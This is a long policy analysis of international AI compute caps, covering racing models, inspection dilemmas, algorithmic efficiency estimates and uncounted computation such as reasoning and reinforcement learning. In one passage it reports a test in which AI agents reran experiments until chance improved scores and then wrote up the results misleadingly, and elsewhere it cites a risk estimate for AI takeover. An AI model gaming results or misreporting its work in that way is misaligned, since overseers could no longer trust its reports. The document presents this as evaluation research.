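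Real governments can also watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh model this for two competing firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and think their results might extend to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and the risk of disaster appears once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, a constant race is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and pacing are both possible, as in the trust dilemma.

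A leader's government would struggle to win support for their pacing equilibrium. The leader advances only as fast as safety does, while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, and then both advance together. If safety lags too far behind, the leader prefers to keep its lead and race. Secrecy makes restraint harder still, because firms that can hide their newest models for some time before deploying them can cheat and build a lead unseen. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may survive only if that delay is short enough.

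### Speed against safety

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

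Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each team can improve its chances by taking a little less care, and stops when the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. That happens at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity mean less care. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. If they all know everything, the leader cuts safety just far enough that the second team gains nothing by undercutting it, which gives s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. With µ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

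| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger here because rivals who discover that they are nearly level take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can still be safer than private when enmity is low and capability matters little. They also assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise its benefit outweighs this danger, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Small leads might well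 decide a race to an intelligence explosion, so public knowledge could be more dangerous than private knowledge in that race.

This is awkward for a cap that depends on disclosure, because enforcing a chip quota requires each state to reveal its stock of chips, a large part of its capability. The quota may also narrow the gap between the two states. With e = 1 and full information, if the leader's advantage falls from 0.6 to 0.3, its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 60 to 30 percent.

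But the teams in the model have no agreement to keep, and they choose only once. If they could respond to each other over time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they would need to know whether the other side was still holding back. The two results are compatible if we distinguish knowing whether a rival is complying from knowing how capable it is. Negotiators would want inspectors to confirm that a training run stayed below the ceiling without learning how good the resulting model is. MIRI's draft makes this difficult because both American and Chinese inspectors would examine a developer's code and data before approving a medium-sized run.

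### Why inspection is hard to accept

Arming is expensive, so two rivals should usually prefer a deal that keeps the same balance of power for less money. But such deals are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, do not think fear of cheating alone can explain this, because a state can always prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors in. They think states are also deterred by what else the inspectors would learn.

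In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. A deal requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the watching state would rather use the information to attack or out-arm the other. If satellites and spies are good enough, the states can agree without inspections. Otherwise, they can agree only if some level of inspection would deter cheating without revealing too much. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be available in the model, however great the temptation to cheat.

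Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case of failure. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside, since Iraq had hidden its nuclear programme before. Both governments would have done better with a verified deal than with the 2003 war.

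An AI limit looks difficult by the same criteria. Coe and Vaynman expect more intrusive inspections where the restricted activity is small, quick, or easily mistaken for civilian work, and a forbidden training run can look much like a permitted one. The machines to be inspected also hold the secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them, and physically examine the hardware. These inspectors would probably catch most illicit training, but they would also be well placed to steal model weights and research methods.

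A chip quota should be easier to accept than a training compute cap, because counting the chips in a declared building reveals less than checking what they calculate. An R&D compute cap would be harder to accept than either, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of individual experiments. But even a quota requires inspectors to search for undeclared chips, and some of the places worth searching will be military.

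### Where the competition goes next

Once two states can no longer buy more computation, they will spend the money elsewhere, most obviously on researchers. By the square-root rule, doubling the research staff on the same chips makes research about 40 percent faster. Secret methods also become more valuable. If both sides must train at the same scale, a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency gives one side as much effective compute as training at twice the cap, and stealing that method may be easier than hiding a data centre. American chip controls have already pushed in this direction. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese companies turned to algorithms and engineering to make up for a shortage of chips.

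A limit on chips would also affect the two countries differently. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* credits China with advantages in data, manufacturing and human capital, and Lawfare adds batteries, power generation and robotics. The United States has most of the chips, so a quota would restrict its strongest input without restricting China's. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, alongside disarmament and stability, as one of the three main reasons states negotiate over weapons. So Washington might prefer a cap on training runs, which would leave it free to use its larger stock of chips to run more copies of permitted models.

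The level of a cap matters as much as its kind. Suppose a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP takes effect when the leader has just reached it and the follower's largest run is a tenth as big. If the follower's runs grow fivefold a year, they match the leader's in about 17 months. Until then the ceiling restricts only the leader, which loses the part of its lead that came from larger training runs. A ceiling below both states' largest past runs, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, restricts both from the first day. A chip quota could instead cut both states' chip stocks by the same proportion, though the follower may not want to make its inferiority permanent.

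### Can one side slow down alone?

People who want a treaty usually assume that a country that slowed down alone would lose its lead. The essay *America First* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement, on the premise that only one country can currently build a frontier model. Avi Parrack, of Forethought, makes a more detailed case in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), arguing that the American lead of a few months in research matters less than an advantage in AI compute of about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which by the square-root rule makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On this argument, the United States could give up some of its lead to work on safety and security, set its research compute at twice China's, and pull ahead again later.

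The argument is plausible for a voluntary American slowdown, but it depends on how each country organises its chips. If China pooled all its compute in one project while American compute stayed divided equally among five companies, each American company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project, and its research would be about a third faster instead of nearly twice as fast. Parrack lists pooling and a failure of export controls among the objections to consider. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that executives at Tencent and DeepSeek have called chips their most serious shortage. This supports the idea that the compute lead is real, but the lead may not be secure. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate in June, pointed to recent news of chip smuggling and loopholes in the controls.

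Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow progress at all, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. These setbacks show that haste delayed one company, but not that a slower company would have avoided them. None of this supports a chip quota set at parity. In Parrack's account, the United States can pace itself because it keeps more chips than China, and an equal quota would remove that advantage.

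The AI Futures Project gives a different reason for the United States to start alone. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal, so China slows down as well. China would slow almost as much as the United States if it mostly copies American work, but it would keep advancing if it has learned to make its own algorithmic gains. The group would let the United States loosen its limits if China accelerated. In its illustrative estimate, a full-speed transition carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and American regulation reduces this to about 40 percent while keeping the country ahead.

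A 40 percent risk explains why the same group still wants a treaty. Lifland argues that making the danger very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require China's cooperation. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This argument depends on the slowdown needing to last many years. If one or two would be enough, the case for acting alone is much stronger.

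In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States need not lose its lead through coordinated pacing. He wants to coordinate with China on safety, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also wants to keep export controls, and he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The controls protect the lead that allows the United States to slow down. They also make an agreement less attractive to China, which would have to slow down while its rival continued to deny it chips. Stafford and Trager's follower gets something in return for its restraint. To give China something in return while keeping the controls, Amodei would need to offer something other than hardware.

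Sceptics expect a rival to use whatever time it gets. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor who once worked at OpenAI, calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage and, as Roussel and colleagues recount, pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. That plan is decent evidence of what Chinese companies would do if the United States stopped alone, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do under a cap that bound both countries.

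The sceptics have a stronger case if the two governments see the danger differently. Suppose that, in the example of two equal states, American leaders put C at 3 and Chinese leaders put it at 1. China would then race whatever the United States did, and a unilateral American pause would achieve little. But China would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, by 0.50 to 0.28, so it could accept a verified cap as long as neither side could cheat unnoticed.

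## Measured efficiency gains under a fixed compute ceiling

Two states could obey a training compute cap and still build better models every year, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more capability from the permitted FLOP. How long the cap held capability down would depend on how fast researchers found these methods and how many of them work without the large training runs the cap forbids.

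### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers describe a better method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a given score and the new one needs 10^22, the gain is threefold. The most direct way to measure it is to train the same model with and without the method, but few researchers can afford this at large scale. Most estimates therefore come from models that companies have already released. Some analysts pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell from one model to the next. Others fit an equation that relates capability to training compute and release date, and credit better methods with the improvement that compute does not explain.

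In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. MIRI's threefold figure comes from this work, which covers only pre-training and uses data that end before the first reasoning models.

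Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, including one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, and one from Aaron Scher, a co-author of MIRI's draft. The essay also gives its author's own best guess, a tenfold efficiency gain each year, which includes gains from post-training.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range given |
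|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold (Epoch AI lists 3) | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because few companies disclose their training compute and because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The fitted equations also tend to assume that every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the result badly, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of Ho and colleagues' figure. A simpler comparison, between two OpenAI models, supports a middle value. gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but scores far higher on a multiple-choice knowledge test, which implies a gain of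 two- to fivefold a year. Overall, the evidence supports an estimate of "several-fold a year", but not a precise figure.

Better data probably explains a large part of the gain. Larger models generate some of that data, and analysts usually don't count those models' compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of its teacher, the larger model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. Under a cap below the frontier, nobody could train a stronger teacher, so developers could use this method to approach existing models but would struggle to surpass them.

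### What 36 known methods cost to develop

A cap would slow efficiency gains if researchers needed large amounts of compute to find new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much they had used. Peter Barnett, another co-author of MIRI's draft, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from three earlier models in the same families. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper. Where the paper named the hardware, Barnett also recorded its speed.

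The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could now do that in little more than a day. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and the researchers only had to show that they ran properly. But some of those nine needed a lot of hardware. Work on one scheme for splitting a model across chips used a cluster as fast as 480 H100s.

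Barnett then asked how many of the 36 algorithmic innovations could have been developed under a strict compute limit. About half needed no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, on the order of 10^21, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These hypothetical limits apply to a researcher's whole budget, for example 10^21 FLOP a month, so they resemble an R&D compute cap or a tiny chip quota. A cap on single training runs would restrict research even less. The innovation that used the most compute, training a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments, so MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would not have prevented any of the 36 innovations on the list.

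The study's main weakness is that it looks back at methods already known to work. A laboratory that publishes one successful method may have tried twenty others, and Barnett could not count those failures or, in many cases, the later tests that showed the method working at scale. The totals are therefore a lower bound on what researchers used, but not on what they needed, since people short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop bad ones earlier. The list also leaves out post-training and whatever the closed laboratories have kept secret.

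The finding about eight H100s is less well supported than the one about GPT-2. Barnett's table lists the hardware for only 23 of the innovations, and 13 of those fit within eight H100s. The missing entries include several of the most compute-intensive methods, such as DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The experiments for that method took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken eight H100s more than a year.

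The compute needed to develop innovations has also risen, growing about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. Seven of the eight from 2024 took more than thirty times GPT-2's compute. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress. A quota would therefore be more likely to limit research in 2028 than in 2020, provided that researchers are using more compute because their work requires it and not just because more is available.

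### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, though a few have mattered far more than the rest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which ones produced the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models and replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the components and the Transformer itself gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold if their separate gains are multiplied. Adding published estimates for methods they could not test brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

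Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers of various sizes with their predecessors, LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, contributes another 3.7-fold gain at that budget, and everything else contributes 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88 percent of this gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

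If this is right, much of what looked like steady progress from new inventions came from two old ones, whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models. A training compute cap would stop that growth. Using an earlier version of the same results, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled about every thirteen months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

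Progress under a cap could be slower or faster than the thirteen-month figure suggests. Nearly all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP came from the Transformer, so progress would be much slower without another invention of that importance. But MIRI's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, a million times higher, and scale-dependent methods deliver more of their benefit at that level. Forethought also points out that Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, whereas other studies find gains of seven- to twentyfold that increase with compute. Correcting this would make past progress look even more dependent on scale.

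The evidence for scale dependence comes from very small models, all with fewer than 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues extended the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude, so a slight error in the slope would greatly change the 352-fold figure. They ran no experiments on training data. Ho and colleagues found negligible scale dependence in their historical models, but this is weak evidence against it because compute rose over time, making it hard to tell a method that improves with scale from a series of new methods. Epoch AI makes a better objection in its essay, which is that capabilities recently improved for a year in which training compute hardly grew. Better data explains that more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

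Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the idea more directly by adding known methods to two sizes of a GPT-2-style model. They had predicted that two forms of attention (the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another) that use less compute would help only at large scale, while the other methods would help at any size. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

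| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A researcher limited to the smaller model would have rejected both forms of attention. Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that the remaining methods helped at both sizes, so a freeze on compute would not end progress. But the combined gain from those methods fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, which suggests that small experiments can also overstate a method's benefit. The study compared only two sizes and trained neither model to completion, so it is unclear how either trend would continue.

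Josephson (2025), a co-author of that study, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of past gains, and expects limits on hardware to slow their discovery. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though frontier runs have grown so large that the world's compute can support fewer of them. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That reply supports a chip quota more than a cap on single runs, because a hundred H100s perform about 10^23 FLOP in a month, which even MIRI's ceiling would allow.

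Barnett's results conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they appear to. Researchers discovered the Transformer with very little compute, among the least of any innovation on Barnett's list. It gave by far the largest gain in the later study, but developers needed enormous training runs to get most of its value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have the training compute to exploit them. Unused methods would then accumulate under a cap and make the catch-up after it ended more sudden.

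### Could AI systems find the methods instead?

All of these estimates describe research by people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether AI agents could invent a training method on their own. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. For comparison, it used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

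Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote up the results misleadingly. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, apparently recalled the paper from their training data but still could not match its results, so implementing ideas was an obstacle as well as coming up with them.

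This is a single task, and agents' scores on it have been rising quickly. It is also weak evidence about the many smaller jobs AI already helps human researchers with, where METR found a large speed-up at Anthropic. The task matters for a cap because it took so little compute. If the GPUs were H100s, each agent had about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the level at which MIRI would begin to monitor a training run. The agents failed because they lacked skill, and a training compute cap would not stop later models from gaining it through better methods.

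### How long a cap holds

Suppose a cap sits 100-fold below the largest training run to date, and efficiency grows r-fold a year. New models trained at the cap will match the old frontier after t years, where

t = ln(100) / ln(r)

At 3.5-fold a year this takes 3.7 years. With an eight-month doubling it takes 4.4 years, and with a thirteen-month doubling 7.2 years.

| Growth in efficiency | Cap 10-fold below | Cap 100-fold below | Cap 500-fold below |
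|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 3.5-fold a year | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| Doubling every 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.0 years |
| Doubling every 13 months | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 9.7 years |

Until that date, new models would be no better than old ones still available. Afterwards, developers could legally train models more capable than any that existed when the cap began.

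The last column corresponds roughly to the gap between MIRI's ceiling and Grok 4, the largest run on record, but that gap overstates the delay the ceiling would cause, because some models came close to the frontier with far less compute. Scher and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, developers working at 10^24 FLOP would match those two in a little over a year. Negotiators should therefore measure the gap from the most efficient model near the frontier, not from the largest one.

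The table also assumes that the cap does not affect efficiency growth. That is reasonable for a cap on single runs, which permits most experiments, but not for a chip quota. In Whitfill and colleagues' research equation, with the same assumptions as before, freezing the compute for experiments makes efficiency rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant proportion. A tenfold gain then takes about 7 years and a hundredfold gain about 79. The 79-year figure is not a prediction, because the equation leaves out researchers, and AI researchers could shorten the time enormously. Still, the quota changes the result much more than the choice between an eight-month and a thirteen-month doubling time. Neither limit lasts forever. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that leading companies may delay developers with little compute from catching up by keeping methods secret, but cannot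 prevent it unless shared progress stops completely.

### Lowering the threshold or restricting research

Drafters can begin by setting the cap lower than they think necessary. In a post explaining its ceiling, MIRI notes that nobody knows how much training compute superintelligence would require. Companies can predict a larger model's performance from smaller models only if methods and data stay the same. MIRI also expects one to two years to pass before any agreement takes effect. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would by then be as good as one trained with 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the post was written. The drafters also think that existing models may already be near some dangerous capabilities, including automated AI research.

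This margin would require governments to give up useful models that may be safe. They might also find the number hard to defend. A commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26.

Efficiency gains eventually use up any margin, so one remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule. MIRI's text allows for changes after the agreement takes effect. To hold capability steady against a 3.5-fold yearly gain, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 8 × 10^22 after two years and to 10^22 after 3.7. Inspection would become harder with each reduction. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 should cost around ten thousand, which a great many companies and university groups could afford. After about eighteen months,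 the threshold would fall below 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in nine months, and anyone may keep that many undeclared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, therefore warns that monitoring must either cover a growing amount of compute or cover a large amount from the start.

A schedule also requires negotiators to guess the rate of efficiency gains in advance. If they assume 3.5-fold a year and the actual rate is tenfold, a permitted run after two years will have eight times the effective compute they intended. If efficiency instead doubles every thirteen months, the threshold by then will be less than a third as high as it could have been. Governments could wait for measurements and adjust, but current measurements differ by more than these errors, and a state that benefits from the delay could always dispute them.

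MIRI's draft relies more on the other remedy, restricting research. One part of this is fairly practical, because inspectors who already see a developer's code can check that a medium-sized run uses only methods that existed before the agreement. Stopping people from inventing new methods is much harder. Thirteen of Barnett's innovations would have fitted on eight H100s, half the number that an owner may leave undeclared, so inspectors could not rely on watching chips. Scher and colleagues propose measures including interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". A ban would also forbid some work that mainly makes harmless models cheaper, and it would require two rival governments to trust each other's account of what ideas their scientists were exploring.

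Whether the ban is worthwhile despite that drawback depends largely on how much of the efficiency gain depends on scale. Forethought argues that if most gains need growing training runs, a cap stays effective for longer than the threefold figure suggests, and the case for policing research weakens. The same reasoning counts against the opposite policy of slowing research while training runs grow. *AI 2040*, for example, would let runs increase from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. As runs grow, scale-dependent methods become easier to notice. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM a hundredfold at today's scale, so somebody would almost certainly notice it. If two rivals could agree on only one of the two limits, the cap on training compute would be the better choice, unless the gains from better data and post-training do not depend on scale.

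## Capability gained from computation that a training cap does not count

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. On Anthropic's internal capability index they score 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A cap on pre-training compute would not have counted the computation used for that reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning, training data written by other models, and large numbers of small experiments can also raise capability while adding little to the FLOP that a narrow cap counts. Drafters can widen the definition to cover some of this computation, but inspectors then have much more to check.

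### Longer reasoning

The operator of a reasoning model can often get a better answer by letting it write out more steps, or by running it several times and picking the best attempt. These methods use more inference compute, but they don't count as training because they don't change the model's parameters.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI made that estimate in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so it is only a rough guide to current ones. If ten times the inference compute is worth ten times the pre-training compute, an operator could make up for a training cap 100 times lower by using 100 times the inference compute. If it is worth only three times, the operator would need about 16,000 times the inference compute, which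 may be out of reach because the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

The gains from longer reasoning are also uneven, and are largest on tasks that have many steps or answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. But an operator can use a thousand times more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one, whereas a larger model needs more computation for every task. A government that wanted superhuman performance on a few problems might accept using that much computation on them.

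A training cap can't easily count this computation, because users decide how long a model reasons, often long after its developer has finished training it. Drafters would need a separate limit on running models. Aguirre gives the example of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s, so that limit would still allow very long reasoning on any single problem.

### Reinforcement learning after the main run

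In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pre-training, analysts look at pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^loss, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

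In December 2026 Anthropic published its capability scores for several OpenAI models alongside their losses. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model with better pre-training, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the index. o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. Three versions of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet, also with similar losses, scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer reasoning it teaches, and the index belongs to one of OpenAI's competitors, but neither problem easily explains such a wide gap between o3 and GPT-4.5.

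Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader estimate, based on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the perplexity of the pre-trained model it was built on. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (52 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent) would have continued if pre-trained models had stopped improving.

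Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed frontier models, or to a world where a limit on pre-training made everyone concentrate on other methods. The result also doesn't directly measure the effect of a training compute cap, because developers in the sample were free to use more compute for reinforcement learning each year, which a broad cap would restrict. On the other hand, a cap on FLOP would not hold perplexity fixed, because pre-training methods keep improving.

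Reinforcement learning is the easiest of the uncounted kinds of computation to bring under a cap. It changes the model's parameters and has a definite start and end, so a treaty can add its FLOP to the total. Ord puts the post-training of Grok 4 at about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling for an entire training run. But Grok 4 does not seem to have gained much from this training, so a count of reinforcement-learning FLOP may be a poor guide to capability.

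### Generated data and small experiments

Suppose a model can solve a hard problem only after long reasoning. Its developer can run it thousands of times, keep the correct solutions, and train a new model to produce them more directly. The new model can then attempt harder problems, and the developer can repeat the process. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 in roughly this way, on data from many runs of o1.

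There is no good way to convert generated data into an equivalent amount of training compute. o3 scores 6.5 points above o1 with nearly the same loss, but some of that gain may come from more or better reinforcement learning. A cap could count the FLOP used to generate the data, and Aguirre's definition already includes computation that prepares data for fine-tuning, but this computation is hard to trace. Solved problems may come from an older model, from customers' conversations or from a rival's service, and an inspector who finds them in a training set can't tell from the text how much computation produced them.

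Small experiments raise capability indirectly by showing researchers which methods to use in a large run. If λ/β has the value that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, doubling the compute for experiments eventually raises algorithmic efficiency about 1.9-fold. Their model leaves out researchers, so this figure may well be too high. Only a cap on R&D compute could cover these experiments.

### Two attempts to count more

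MIRI's draft covers post-training with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. Those models may already have had pre-training far above the new ceiling, so a modest amount of reinforcement learning might improve them a lot. The 10^23 limit is a thousandth of Ord's figure for Grok 4's post-training. The draft mostly does not restrict long reasoning by existing models, and it relies on research bans for small experiments. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the agreement's technical body could also test new models and revise the thresholds, and emergency changes could last up to thirty days before the United States and China must approve them.

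Larsen and Dean propose accounting for all the work a company's chips do. The company would log each job with its user, model, data and chip-hours, and record whether the output feeds into training. It would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and publish the totals once an independent auditor had checked them. Reinforcement learning, generated data, small experiments and internal coding agents would all count towards the R&D compute cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research inputs needs records like these, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

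Customer use that feeds training is awkward to classify because the same computation serves a customer and produces training data. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, such use takes 2 percent of a company's compute. They count it as capabilities compute, even if the company paraphrases the text before training on it. But a company may decide to train on a conversation months after it took place, so an auditor might have to revise totals the company had already published.

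Safety research that also raises capability is even harder to classify. For instance, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research escape the cap. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer some exemptions so that companies can use the remaining compute to improve safety and give outsiders access to their models.

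*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to test rules for dividing a company's compute. Under one rule, the company commits in advance to fixed shares for safety, capabilities and customers. In the model it lost little by doing so, even before anyone knew how well the safety research would work. The loss was no longer small when safety work also advanced capability, which suggests why the overlap between the two matters.

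Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computation as negligible. That is reasonable for estimating a company's total compute, but less so for predicting how fast it will progress, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more FLOP than GPT-2. Measurement error is another weakness. Larsen and Dean think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company allowed to use 15 percent for research could be using 21 percent. By the square-root rule, its research would run about 18 percent faster than at the permitted level.

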